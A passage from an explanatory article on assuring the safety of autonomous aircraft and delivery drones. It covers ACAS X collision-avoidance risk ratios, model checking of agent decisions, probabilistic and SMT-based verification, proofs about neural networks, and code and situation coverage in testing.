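Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduced the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125) if one aircraft had it, and by a factor of about 62 (a risk ratio of about 0.016) if both had it and their pilots followed its advice.

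With this measure, nobody has to say whether any single piece of advice was correct. Engineers simulate a large number of encounters and count how many end too close. This allows for decisions that might look wrong in isolation. ACAS X picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\,C(s,a),$$

where $b(s)$ is the probability that the aircraft are in situation $s$, and $C(s,a)$ is the cost in the table for taking action $a$ there. Suppose the other aircraft is slightly above with a probability of 60% and slightly below with a probability of 40%. If descending costs 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, its average cost is 46. Climbing, with those costs reversed, averages 64. If waiting for another sensor reading costs 30 either way, the system waits.

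The costs also discourage unnecessary alerts, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce results for ACAS Xa, the version that replaces TCAS. It issued 52% fewer alerts than TCAS on one set of simulated encounters, and had fewer near collisions on three others:

| Encounter set | Simulated encounters | Near collisions per million, TCAS | Near collisions per million, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
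|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 6.0 million | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |

These figures compare ACAS Xa with TCAS, so they are not risk ratios in the sense above. They also depend heavily on which encounters are used. With the same rules, TCAS had nearly 200 times as many near collisions per encounter in SA01 as in LLCEM.

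A numerical requirement was possible because there was only one hazard (another aircraft), a short list of manoeuvres, and a good record of how aircraft behave. Katz and colleagues describe a statistical model, based on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, that can generate as many realistic encounters as engineers need. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), the field generally accepts such encounter sets as standards for measuring performance. One of the sets is for aircraft that hover.

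Someone still had to judge how many extra alerts were worth one fewer near collision. Costello and Xu class collision avoidance as a task that needs no pilot judgement, unlike choosing a landing site, but that is true of a fixed separation distance, not of this trade-off. Lee and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that suddenly climbs into the path of another. Earlier warnings would reduce this risk, but pilots would then receive more alerts in harmless encounters. The ACAS X team spent 15 months adjusting this balance in advance so that it didn't have to be decided in flight, and the result had to suit regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations.

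The approach has spread to drones. ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu are versions for uncrewed aircraft that can advise turns as well as gentler climbs and descents. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) covers smaller drones that encounter crewed aircraft. The previous edition set safety thresholds without prescribing a design, and did not cover collisions with other drones, obstacles or birds. In a companion guide updated in 2026, ASTM recommends using flight tests to check the simulation models, then using the simulations to calculate the risk ratios.

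A risk ratio still depends on its assumptions, including the traffic model. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (2021) reports that the existing models were not sufficient for small drones below 500 feet, where delivery drones do much of their flying. The factor of 62 for TCAS also depends on the assumption that both pilots follow the system's advice. In 2002, one crew over Überlingen, Germany, followed an air traffic controller's conflicting instruction instead, and the two aircraft collided.

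A low ratio does not guarantee a low accident rate either. If drones without the system had a near collision every 10,000 flight hours, a ratio of 0.1 would reduce that to one every 100,000 hours. If drones then met other aircraft twice as often, the rate would double even with the same software.

A delivery company could try to judge landing decisions in the same way, such as by injuries per million landings. It would then not need to label each choice between waiting and diverting as right or wrong. But it would need a model of how children, dogs, vans and cyclists move around driveways, and no radar network has recorded those movements. It would also have to decide how many deliveries it would abandon to prevent one injury. These obstacles are serious, but they are specific to landing decisions.

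### Requirements for learned software

In ordinary software, engineers can link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. The rule that sends the drone to its backup site with 30 seconds in reserve might be a single comparison in the program, which a tester can check at 29, 30 and 31 seconds. Engineers can also work backwards from the code to find lines that match no requirement, which may make the program do something nobody asked for.

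A neural network has no such line. Training adjusts all the parameters $w$ together to reduce the average error over $N$ examples:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{loss}\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its correct label and $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's answer. Each example can affect almost every parameter, and each answer depends on a large share of them. A parameter that helps the network recognise vans may also help it reject hedges and shadows.

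The position of a parameter has no fixed meaning either. If an engineer swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, the network gives the same answers. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ equivalent arrangements, so a requirement cannot specify in advance which neuron should detect vans. Researchers can sometimes find parts of a trained network that respond to a particular object, but they are far from being able to trace every requirement to specific parameters.

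The ACAS X table is a middle case. An optimisation program calculated all its numbers, so no written requirement dictates any one of them. But each number belongs to a specific situation, such as a certain difference in height and a certain time before the aircraft meet, and an engineer can look up what the system would do there. Researchers have also compressed the table into neural networks, which lose this direct link between number and situation, and used those networks to develop methods of proving how a network behaves.

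For a learned component, engineers can instead write requirements for the things they control or can measure. In the case of a detector that checks driveways for vehicles, these might be:

- the data, such as which vehicles, seasons and times of day the training images must include, and who checks the labels;
- the operational design domain, such as daylight, dry weather and paved driveways;
- the measured performance, such as missing no more than one vehicle in a thousand on images that played no part in training.

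As with Pai's road signs, an average can hide a group of cases that the network always misses. If white vans on snow are such a group and make up one in 5,000 vehicles, the company could apply the limit of one in a thousand to them separately. By the same arithmetic as for Weiser's gust simulations, it would then need about 3,000 independent images of them with no misses to be 95% confident that the network meets the limit. Collecting that many at random would take about 15 million images of vehicles, so the company would have to seek them out or stage them. It could also exclude snow from the operational design domain, but then the drone would need a reliable way to recognise snow.

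## Proving properties of decision-making software

Engineers can try to prove that software meets a written requirement. Fisher, Dennis, Webster and Veres have made the strongest case that this works for decisions. They accept that nobody can search through every position, speed and gust, but a rational agent works with a limited number of simple facts and written plans. Its choices therefore form a discrete space that a computer can search completely.

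*Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, compares a drone's decision-making agent with a pilot. The paper notes that the maker of a crewed aircraft does not have to certify the pilot, because everyone assumes that a qualified crew will fly it. Engineers can at least try to inspect an agent's reasoning in advance for every situation, which is impossible with a pilot's.

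### Searching every choice

Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a program or model for violations of a stated property. Dennis and colleagues apply it to the agent by itself.

The researchers first isolate the agent from the rest of the system. In their satellite software, a separate program turns numbers such as fuel pressure into facts such as "thruster x is broken", and the agent receives only those facts. The researchers can therefore list everything the agent could ever perceive by reading that program's code.

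Next they replace the sensors and the autopilot with a stub that supplies facts from the list. Each time the agent acts, the stub picks at random which facts are true, and the model checker follows every possible pick. For the delivery drone, the facts might be "a vehicle is on the site", "the backup site is within reach" and "the battery is at the emergency level", which gives eight combinations after each action. The checker skips states it has already explored, so the search can finish even though a flight has no fixed length.

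At every state, the checker tests the property. If it finds a violation, it stops and prints the events that led there.

The property itself also has to change. A safety property normally has the form

$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad},$$

which means that nothing bad ever happens. Checking it would take a model of the vans, the wind and everything else that could go wrong. Dennis and colleagues check this instead:

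$$\Box\,B\,\neg\text{bad}.$$

The English explanation of the formula is that the agent never believes that something bad happens. The formula itself requires slightly more, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. A drone that has not yet looked at the driveway has no belief either way, so it satisfies the English sentence but not the formula. The formula is better for a landing rule because it rules out descending without looking.

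The researchers have to add assumptions to prove anything about the outside world, and they state these as part of the theorem. In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped in rubble. The checker established that if the robot never sees the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will actually find the person, Dennis and colleagues also assumed that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares that the robot has just left.

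### A drone that is wrong about the driveway

Suppose the delivery drone's program has a rule that it may descend only when it believes the site is clear. An engineer could express this as

$$\Box\,(\text{descend} \Rightarrow B\,\text{clear})$$

and the model checker could confirm it for every combination of perceptions. If the camera then misses a white van on snow, the drone lands on it, and the theorem is still true.

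To protect the van, the engineer also needs

$$B\,\text{clear} \Rightarrow \text{clear},$$

which is a claim about the detector. Dennis and colleagues are explicit that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its effects.

This division of labour is still useful because it turns a general worry about landing on vans into a measurable requirement for one component, such as the limit of one missed vehicle in a thousand. It also helps accident investigators tell whether a drone chose badly or chose sensibly based on bad information.

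But the belief version of safety has a weakness that better sensors would not fix. The less the designer has told the agent about danger, the easier the property is to satisfy, since an agent with no concept of a cable never believes that it is descending onto one. Beliefs in these programs are also either present or absent. If the detector reports "clear" whenever it calculates a probability above 50%, the agent treats a 55% chance of being clear the same as a 99% chance, and the proof does not distinguish a cautious program from a reckless one.

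The stub also simplifies time by changing the facts only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time. That is reasonable for a program that decides within milliseconds. This simplification matters more if the program treats a 20-second descent as one action, because a child could run onto the driveway halfway down and the agent could not notice. The designer would have to break the descent into shorter steps and require a new check before each one.

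In another respect the stub is too demanding, because it supplies combinations of inputs that could hardly occur, such as a car's driver braking and accelerating at once. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor might report this, so the extra cases are sometimes useful. But these cases also make some reasonable properties false. For example, "The drone eventually lands on the driveway" fails because the stub can report a van there forever, so the engineer has to assume that the van leaves at some point.

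Replacing the stub with a realistic simulation can make the check less thorough, as Webster and colleagues explain in the later study that checked 23 properties. If a sensor reports only whether another aircraft is approaching head-on, the checker covers every case by trying "yes" and "no". In a detailed simulation, the other aircraft might never approach head-on, and then the checker would never examine the agent's response. Detail is unavoidable, however, when a rule mentions a distance. For the 500-foot rule, the researchers had the checker repeat the encounter for every sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, about a thousand cases. The drone kept the required distance in all of them, though the other aircraft flew the same path each time.

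A proof about decisions can also be combined with a proof about motion. Other researchers had proved that cars on a motorway will not collide if each accelerates or changes lane only when certain formulas show that it is safe. Dennis and colleagues wrote agents with further goals, such as reaching the speed limit and following the lane rules of the UK Highway Code. The checker confirmed that these agents accelerate or change lane only when they believe it is safe, so the new goals had not undermined the earlier proof. This result again assumes that another program correctly works out when it is safe.

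### What the searches cost and what they found

The satellite agent gives an idea of how much computing power the checks need. The agent has to move to its place in a formation and switch fuel lines if a thruster breaks, and Dennis and colleagues ran the checks on a laptop.

| What the check allowed for | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no failures | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One satellite, one thruster may break | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
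| One satellite, any of three thrusters may break | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| The leader of four satellites, changing formation | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The properties differ from row to row, so the times are only roughly comparable. The property in the third row is weaker than the one in the second. It is that the satellite either believes it is holding its position or believes it has a broken thruster. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that the satellite recovers from failures of all three thrusters, but the search would have become too large, so they proved recovery for one thruster.

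The longest search covered about three and a half states per second, which is extremely slow for a computer. It was slow because the checker runs the real agent program, with every step of its Java code, instead of a simplified model. Webster and colleagues measured the difference in their 2011 work on the Rules of the Air. They first wrote a simple model of the decision-making by hand, and a standard checker tested each rule on it in milliseconds. They then wrote a proper agent with 44 plans, and testing the same three rules took minutes to hours.

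A hand-written model may not match the software that runs on the drone. Dennis and colleagues have tried a compromise, in which the slow tool generates a model from the agent program and a faster checker searches it. They called slowness the most urgent problem with their method.

The searches found mistakes that testing had missed. The satellite code is the most convincing case, because its programmers did not write it with verification in mind and had already tested it in simulation and on a hardware rig. The model checker still found gaps, such as the agent's lack of a plan for a thruster that breaks after the satellite has abandoned its manoeuvre, or for one that breaks again after a successful repair. The programmers added plans for both.

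Webster and colleagues found a more worrying error in their uncrewed aircraft. Its agent received a new fuel reading at three points in each flight but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different fuel readings at once, and might have approved a route that the aircraft did not have enough fuel to fly. Simulated flights had not revealed the error because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. The model checker found it in under six minutes. After the correction, the checker needed almost two hours to confirm that no such case remained, because it had to complete the search instead of stopping at the first violation.

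In the 2011 work, the researchers deliberately removed the rule that gives avoiding a collision priority over navigation, so the aircraft would start turning right to avoid another aircraft and then turn left towards its route. The checker found this error too. A planted error is weaker evidence than an accidental one, because the researchers knew that one of their three properties would expose it.

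### Adding probabilities

The searches so far treat a van that leaves in a minute and a van that stays all day as equally possible. Engineers can use probabilistic model checking to calculate how likely each outcome is.

The simplest model is a Markov chain. It has a set of states, and for each state $s$ a probability $P(s,s')$ of moving to each possible next state $s'$. The probabilities out of a state add up to 1, and they depend only on the current state. To find the chance of reaching a goal within $k$ steps, a program works backwards from the goal:

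$$x_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{k-1}(s').$$

The value $x$ is always 1 at the goal, and $x_0$ is 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the van below the drone has a 20% chance of leaving in any given minute. The chance that it leaves within two minutes is $0.2 + 0.8\times0.2 = 0.36$, and within four minutes it is about 0.59.

A Markov decision process adds choices. In each state, the software first picks an action, and the action determines the probabilities of what happens next. The checker can then compute the lowest or highest probability of reaching the goal over every possible way of choosing:

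$$x_k(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\,x_{k-1}(s'),$$

or the same with a maximum. Here $a$ stands for the action.

The drone above the van can wait, divert or return to base. If the base is always free and a vehicle occupies the backup site 5% of the time, four simple policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Chance of delivery | Chance of a forced landing elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base at once | 0% | 0% |
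| Wait up to two minutes, then return to base | 36% | 0% |
| Wait up to four minutes, then divert | 59% | 2% |
| Wait up to five minutes, then land wherever there is room | 67% | 33% |

An engineer who asks for the highest chance of delivery will get the last policy, which is plainly the worst. No policy has a lower chance of a forced landing than the first, but choosing it on that basis means the company never delivers to an occupied driveway.

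Izzo and colleagues automated this kind of analysis for LISA, the simplified agent that controlled an uncrewed boat looking for mines. Their software translates the agent program into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. They proved that the model is a Markov chain if every plan has a different trigger. If two plans share a trigger, the agent has to choose between them, and the model is a Markov decision process.

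They built both versions for the boat and asked for the minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps:

$$P_{\min=?}\,[\,F^{\le 100}\ \text{mission complete}\,].$$

The $F$ means "at some point in the future". The probability was 0.639 for the Markov chain. For the decision process, in which the boat may either go back at once for areas it has missed or leave them until the end, the minimum probability was 0.636. Izzo and colleagues do not report the maximum, so it is not clear how much that choice matters. Once PRISM had built the model, each query took about two seconds. Izzo and colleagues suggest that the agent could run such queries during a mission and choose the plan with the best chance of success.

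The 36% chance of not finishing in time depends heavily on the probabilities that the designer writes next to each perception in the program. Here the designer gave a probability of 0.5 to the sea becoming too rough. When the boat then asks its operators what to do, there is a 0.6 probability that they tell it to continue and a 0.4 probability that they tell it to abort. Izzo and colleagues give no data for these figures. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it means the 0.64 probability of finishing in time reflects assumptions about the sea and the operators as much as it reflects the boat's behaviour.

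The delivery drone is just as sensitive. If the van's chance of leaving is 10% a minute instead of 20%, the third policy delivers 34% of the time instead of 59%, and its forced landings rise from 2% to just over 3%. In the chain, a van that has been there for three minutes is also as likely to leave in the next minute as one that has just arrived. In reality, it may be less likely to leave, because its driver may have gone inside for lunch. An engineer can fix this by giving each minute its own probability, but then needs data for each of them.

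Simulation can supply some of the missing numbers. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) studies a quadrotor that searches a 4 by 7 metre room for three objects and carries each to a drop site. Small simulations of individual actions provided the figures for an abstract PRISM model of the whole mission. The researchers then simulated complete missions in much more detail, with random faults and object positions. The mission times and the probabilities of certain failures agreed with the limits that PRISM had calculated.

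This suggests that the abstract model left out little that mattered. It also supports using PRISM, since simulation only samples the possible missions and can miss rare ones. But both sets of results rest on simulations of the same quadrotor, and the researchers chose how often the faults occurred, so the agreement does not show that a real quadrotor would fail at the same rate.

### Every obstacle layout within stated limits

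Probabilities don't help an engineer who has no data on where obstacles will be. An alternative is to prove that the drone completes its mission wherever the obstacles are, within limits.

*Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, by Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, does this for a single drone with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. The solver receives a list of conditions with unknowns and either finds values that meet all the conditions or shows that no such values exist.

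Here the unknowns include the surroundings themselves: where each obstacle stands, how wide and tall it is, where the no-fly zones lie and how high the drone may fly. The drone moves through a three-dimensional grid, at most one cell in each direction per step. Its policy stays fixed. It heads for its destination, climbs if an obstacle is in the way and sidesteps if a no-fly zone is. The solver looks for a layout $\theta$ and a flight $X$ such that

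$$\exists\,\theta\ \exists\,X:\quad \text{Run}(X,\theta)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\Phi(X,\theta).$$

$\text{Run}$ means that the flight follows the policy in that layout. $\Phi$ is the mission requirement that the drone land at the destination within a set number of steps without hitting anything, entering a no-fly zone or running out of charge. If the solver finds a solution, it is a specific layout in which the drone fails. If no solution exists, the drone succeeds in every layout within the limits.

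A single solver query can cover far more layouts than testing could. In one set of published ranges, an obstacle can have 25,947 combinations of position and size and a no-fly zone can have 8,649. Four of each give more than $10^{30}$ layouts, all covered by one query. On a grid with 100 cells along each side, the longest such query took under ten seconds. The solver can be this quick because it reasons about many layouts at once. For example, if the drone's path never goes beyond row 28 and every obstacle starts at row 38 or higher, one comparison rules out a collision in all of those layouts.

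Ul Ain and colleagues split the layouts into a safe region, where obstacles stay away from the drone's normal path, and a risky region, where they are on or near it. The solver completed about 71,000 queries about the safe region over five grid sizes and found no failures, though a handful of queries timed out. For the three largest grids, it found a failure in all 10,766 queries about the risky region. In one example, the solver took 0.41 seconds to place a no-fly zone across the drone's path.

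These results are less impressive than they look from the totals. The researchers defined the safe region by its distance from the path, so it is unsurprising that nothing there blocks the path. Their own example of a successful proof compares row 28 with row 38, which a person could have done from a sketch. A failure in the risky region shows only that at least one layout there is bad, and the proportion of bad layouts could be one in ten or one in a billion.

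Two details of the experiment are also hard to follow. The paper describes one query for each of the 16 combinations of obstacles and no-fly zones per grid and region, but then reports thousands of queries without explaining how they differ. The published safe ranges also put every obstacle at least 40 cells along the grid, although the smallest grid is 25 cells wide. Unless the researchers rescaled the ranges, that grid has no permitted layouts, and a property proved for all of them holds only because there are none.

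For the drone over the driveway, the assumptions matter more than these details. The proof assumes that obstacles never move and that the policy responds to the true layout, so the drone cannot overlook anything. The solver checks only the cells where the drone stops, not the space between them. A permitted layout must also have a clear destination, so the proof does not cover a van on the landing site.

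If an engineer relaxed that last condition, the solver would quickly find a layout with an occupied landing site. The engineer would then have to specify what the drone should do in that case before asking for another proof.

### Neural networks that choose a manoeuvre

Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks, most often networks that imitate ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It is less obvious how to do this for a neural network than for an agent's plans or a fixed avoidance policy, which a person can read.

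There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". Each network has 300 hidden neurons, which can form up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns.

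A much smaller network shows how a proof can avoid most of those patterns. Let $d$ be the distance in metres to the nearest object, and let the network have two neurons:

$$n_1 = \max(0,\,d-4), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\,6-d).$$

The drone lands if the score $n_1 - n_2$ is above zero. The aim is to prove that it never lands with an object within 4.5 metres. Two neurons have four on-off patterns. But for every $d$ from 0 to 4.5, the input to $n_2$ is at least 1.5, so $n_2$ is always on and two of the patterns drop out. The first neuron could be on or off, so the proof splits into two cases:

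- If $n_1$ is off, $d$ is at most 4 and the score is $d-6$, which is at most −2.
- If $n_1$ is on, $d$ is between 4 and 4.5 and the score is $2d-10$, which is at most −1.

The score is negative in both cases, so the property holds for every distance in the range.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University built a program called Reluplex that delays such splits as long as possible. It first treats each neuron's input and output as unrelated numbers, which leaves a set of linear equations and limits that a standard method can solve. It then looks for neurons whose output does not match their input and corrects them one at a time. The program splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only when that neuron keeps needing correction, and many neurons never need a split.

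One property tested was that the network does not rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. Reluplex proved this for nearly all of the networks. Checking a single network took from minutes to about two days, depending on the property. Some properties were false for some networks, and some searches ran out of time.

Researchers have since built much faster programs and compare them in an annual competition. Its test cases have included image classifiers with millions of parameters. For these, the programs usually try to prove that a network keeps the same label for a given picture when every pixel changes by a small amount. Such a proof covers only small changes to that one picture. It would show that slightly different lighting cannot make the detector miss a particular van in a particular photograph. To prove that the detector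 never misses a van, someone would first have to define mathematically which of all possible images contain one. This difficulty does not arise for ACAS Xu, because "straight ahead and coming closer" is a range of numbers.

Even for ACAS Xu, sensible advice at each moment does not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart, because each turn changes the network's next input. To check a whole encounter, engineers use closed-loop reachability. They start with a set of possible positions, work out every command the network might give from those positions, compute the set of positions that could result, and repeat. If the set never touches the unsafe region, none of the starting positions leads to an accident.

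The main difficulty is that the computed set of possible states tends to grow. Suppose a drone is between 9.8 and 10.2 metres above the ground, and a network commands a descent of between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second. A second later, the drone is between 8.7 and 9.3 metres up. If the same speed limits continue to hold, after eight seconds it is between 1 and 3 metres up, and the spread has grown from 40 centimetres to 2 metres. The true spread might stay much smaller, perhaps because the network commands a slower descent when the drone is lower, but this calculation does not track which speed goes with which height. A computed collision may therefore be a false alarm. Engineers can get a tighter answer by tracking how speed depends on height or by starting from many smaller sets, but this requires more computing.

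In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran applied closed-loop analysis to the ACAS Xu networks. Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice immediately and another aircraft that flies in a straight line, they found encounters that end in a collision. Although these were research networks based on an early prototype and not the finished system, the result shows how limited a list of proved properties can be. The earlier proofs were all correct, but none showed that the aircraft would stay apart for a whole encounter.

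### Comparing the proofs

| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes | A large case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent model checking, as in Dennis and colleagues | choices are consistent with beliefs | accurate beliefs, for any claim about the world | 16,609 states in 79 minutes |
| Probabilistic model checking, as in Izzo and colleagues | the probability of an outcome | the designer's probabilities | 270,268 states in 40 seconds |
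| SMT search over layouts, as in Ul Ain and colleagues | success in every permitted layout | a true map, fixed obstacles and a clear landing site | four obstacles and four no-fly zones on a 125-cell grid in 16 seconds |
| Case splitting for a network, as in Reluplex | a relation between inputs and scores | inputs that describe the real situation | 300 neurons in up to about two days |
| Closed-loop reachability | no unsafe state during an encounter | a model of how both aircraft move | the same 300-neuron networks |

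The sizes in the last column are not comparable with one another, because a state of a running Java program is much larger than a state in PRISM. The second and third columns matter more for safety. Each method proves something exact, as a stability proof does, but most of what these proofs assume is hard to measure. Engineers can measure the disturbance torque assumed in a stability proof by putting a drone in front of a fan, but it is much harder to find out how often a driveway that looks clear has a cable across it.

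Faster solvers would make it possible to verify systems with more thrusters, more obstacles and larger networks. AI systems that write proofs could reduce the skilled labour that some of these methods need, and a program can check a proof whether a person or an AI wrote it. If proofs took less work, engineers could also test many more candidate requirements and see which ones fail.

Someone would still have to decide what to require. The checker found the fuel error because someone had written down that the agent must eventually delete every belief about its fuel level. Without that requirement, the same search would have finished without reporting an error. Computation also could not settle whether the drone above the van should accept a 2% chance of a forced landing to raise its chance of delivery from 36% to 59%.

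## Testing, coverage and flight hours

A proof about the decision layer depends on assumptions about sensors, timing and surroundings. A flight test needs fewer assumptions because it uses real sensors in real surroundings, but each flight covers only one case. Engineers therefore need a way to judge when they have tested enough. They can measure how much of the code the tests ran, count the kinds of situations the tests included, or add up the hours a drone has flown without a failure.

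### How much of the code the tests ran

Structural coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests exercises. Statement coverage, the weakest common version, requires the tests to run every line at least once. Decision coverage also requires them to produce both outcomes of every yes-or-no decision. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest version in common use for aircraft software, requires the tests to show that changing any single condition within a decision, and nothing else, can change the outcome.

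Suppose the delivery drone should land if

$$\text{site clear} \wedge (\text{customer ready} \vee \text{battery low}).$$

Statement coverage needs one test in which the drone lands, and decision coverage needs another in which it doesn't. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Site clear | Customer ready | Battery low | Drone lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
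| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the site is clear, so they show that this condition affects the decision. The first and third rows show the same for the customer, and the last two for the battery. Testing a decision with 20 independent conditions this way takes about 21 tests, while testing every combination would take about a million.

These four tests can still miss a dangerous mistake. If a programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place, the rule becomes

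$$(\text{site clear} \wedge \text{customer ready}) \vee \text{battery low},$$

and the drone lands on an occupied site whenever its battery is low. The faulty program gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it too. A tester who started from the requirement "never land on an occupied site" would probably have tried an occupied site with a low battery and found the error. Structural coverage works best as a check on tests that engineers have already derived from requirements. If those tests leave some code unused, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the program doesn't need the code.

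### Full coverage of a neural network with two inputs

The code that runs a neural network is mostly a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. The network's behaviour depends on the fitted numbers the loop reads, which structural coverage does not measure.

The two-neuron network from earlier shows the problem. It calculates $n_1=\max(0,d-4)$ and $n_2=\max(0,6-d)$ from the distance $d$ to the nearest object, and the drone lands if $n_1-n_2$ is positive. An engineer tests it at 1 metre, where the drone does not land, and at 7 metres, where it does. These two tests run every line and take each decision both ways. Each decision has only one condition, so they also achieve MC/DC. They switch each neuron on and off too, which satisfies a coverage measure that researchers have proposed specifically for neural networks.

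If training had produced the numbers 2 and 4 instead of 4 and 6, the answers at 1 and 7 metres would be the same, and coverage would again be complete. But the original network lands only when the nearest object is more than 5 metres away, while the new one would land with an object 3.1 metres away.

Full coverage is no harder to reach with a large network than with a small one, because a single image normally turns some neurons on and leaves others off. Two images, one that a detector classifies as clear and one that it classifies as occupied, could cover all the code that runs a network with millions of parameters.

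Testers can measure the network's behaviour directly by sampling it. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a regulator first set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. A program then makes many small random changes to an input and, for each one, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to those values, adjusting them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. On small networks of the ACAS Xu kind, where an exact calculation is possible, the estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method.

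The estimate can be no better than the sample, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. Like the proofs about image classifiers, it covers only small changes to particular pictures. High precision also requires a very large sample. The method averages scores over many inputs, and its bound on the error of that average would require about 1.8 million inputs for a margin of 0.001 at 95% confidence.

### Counting situations

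Situation coverage applies coverage to the drone's surroundings. A tester chooses the variables that seem to matter, divides each into ranges, counts the combinations and records which ones the tests have included.

The tester might choose, for the delivery drone, four kinds of light, four ranges of wind, three kinds of weather, five surfaces, six kinds of object on the site, three speeds for that object, four levels of charge, and whether another aircraft is nearby. That makes 34,560 combinations. If each simulation takes five minutes, running them all once on one computer takes 120 days.

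A common shortcut is to require only that every pair of ranges appear together in some test. There are 415 such pairs here, but one test can cover many of them. Covering them all takes at least 30 tests, because each of the six objects has to appear on each of the five surfaces. The shortcut can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a white van, snow and low sun, so testers usually add the combinations that worry them most.

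Running all 34,560 tests would still leave gaps, because each combination stands for many different scenes and the tests include only one of them. The tester may also have left out a variable. If steam was left out, for example, a drone whose camera fails in steam from a boiler vent could pass every test.

Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2024), in *Situation Coverage Based Safety Analysis of an Autonomous Aerial Drone*, plan to apply situation coverage to drones in mines. They distinguish macro coverage, which concerns the overall situation, from micro coverage, which records the small-scale situations that arise as the system runs. In a delivery, "a person near the site at dusk" would be a macro situation, and "the person steps under the drone when it is three metres up" would be a micro situation. A tester cannot simply list micro situations in advance, because they depend partly on what the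 drone does.

Proma and colleagues propose a method that would turn each moment of a simulation into a diagram of relationships, such as "a person is on the landing area", then measure how varied the diagrams are and generate missing situations. In the first planned test, the drone must stop within three seconds of detecting a person on its landing area. They caution against relying on accident records alone, since these include only accidents that have already happened. Their paper is a research plan, so it does not yet show whether tests with higher coverage find more failures.

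### Competitions to make a simulated drone fail

A program can search for situations in which the drone fails, instead of spreading tests evenly. Researchers compare such programs in the UAV Testing Competition. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), the competition began in 2024 at SBFT, a workshop on search-based and fuzz testing, and ran at both SBFT and the testing conference ICST in 2025 and 2026. Each entry places box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 metres. A simulated drone then flies a set mission using PX4-Avoidance, an obstacle-avoidance system built on the PX4 autopilot. Entries score points for bringing the drone close to an obstacle and for variety, so repeating similar tests adds few points.

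*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes an entry to the 2025 SBFT competition, which counted a pass within 1.5 metres of an obstacle as dangerous. A full simulation can take several minutes, so the entry first screens obstacle layouts with a cruder simulator that uses the same route planner and is about ten times faster. If a full simulation takes five minutes, a computer can run 288 a day, or about 2,900 of the cruder ones. However, the cruder simulator may discard a layout that is dangerous only because of something that simulator leaves out.

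Like the searches for bad autopilot settings, this search needs a clear criterion for failure (here the 1.5 metres) and does not show how often customers would encounter the problems it finds. The boxes in the competition do not move, so it does not test decisions such as how long to wait for a van to leave.

### The gap between simulation and flight

Software that does well in simulation may do worse in the air. Bansal, Wang and colleagues, in *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, attribute this gap to incomplete models of sensors, unrealistic surroundings and oversimplified motion. To test a camera-based landing system, they took images from a second, photorealistic simulator because the one that modelled the aircraft's motion produced coarse images. This narrows only one part of the gap.

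*Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*, by Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, describes a drone that inspects newly blasted tunnels that people cannot safely enter. If the drone loses contact with its pilot, it has to fly home on its own, because its battery could ignite methane or coal dust in a crash. The first version recorded the pilot's commands and reversed them to retrace a route that had been free of obstacles.

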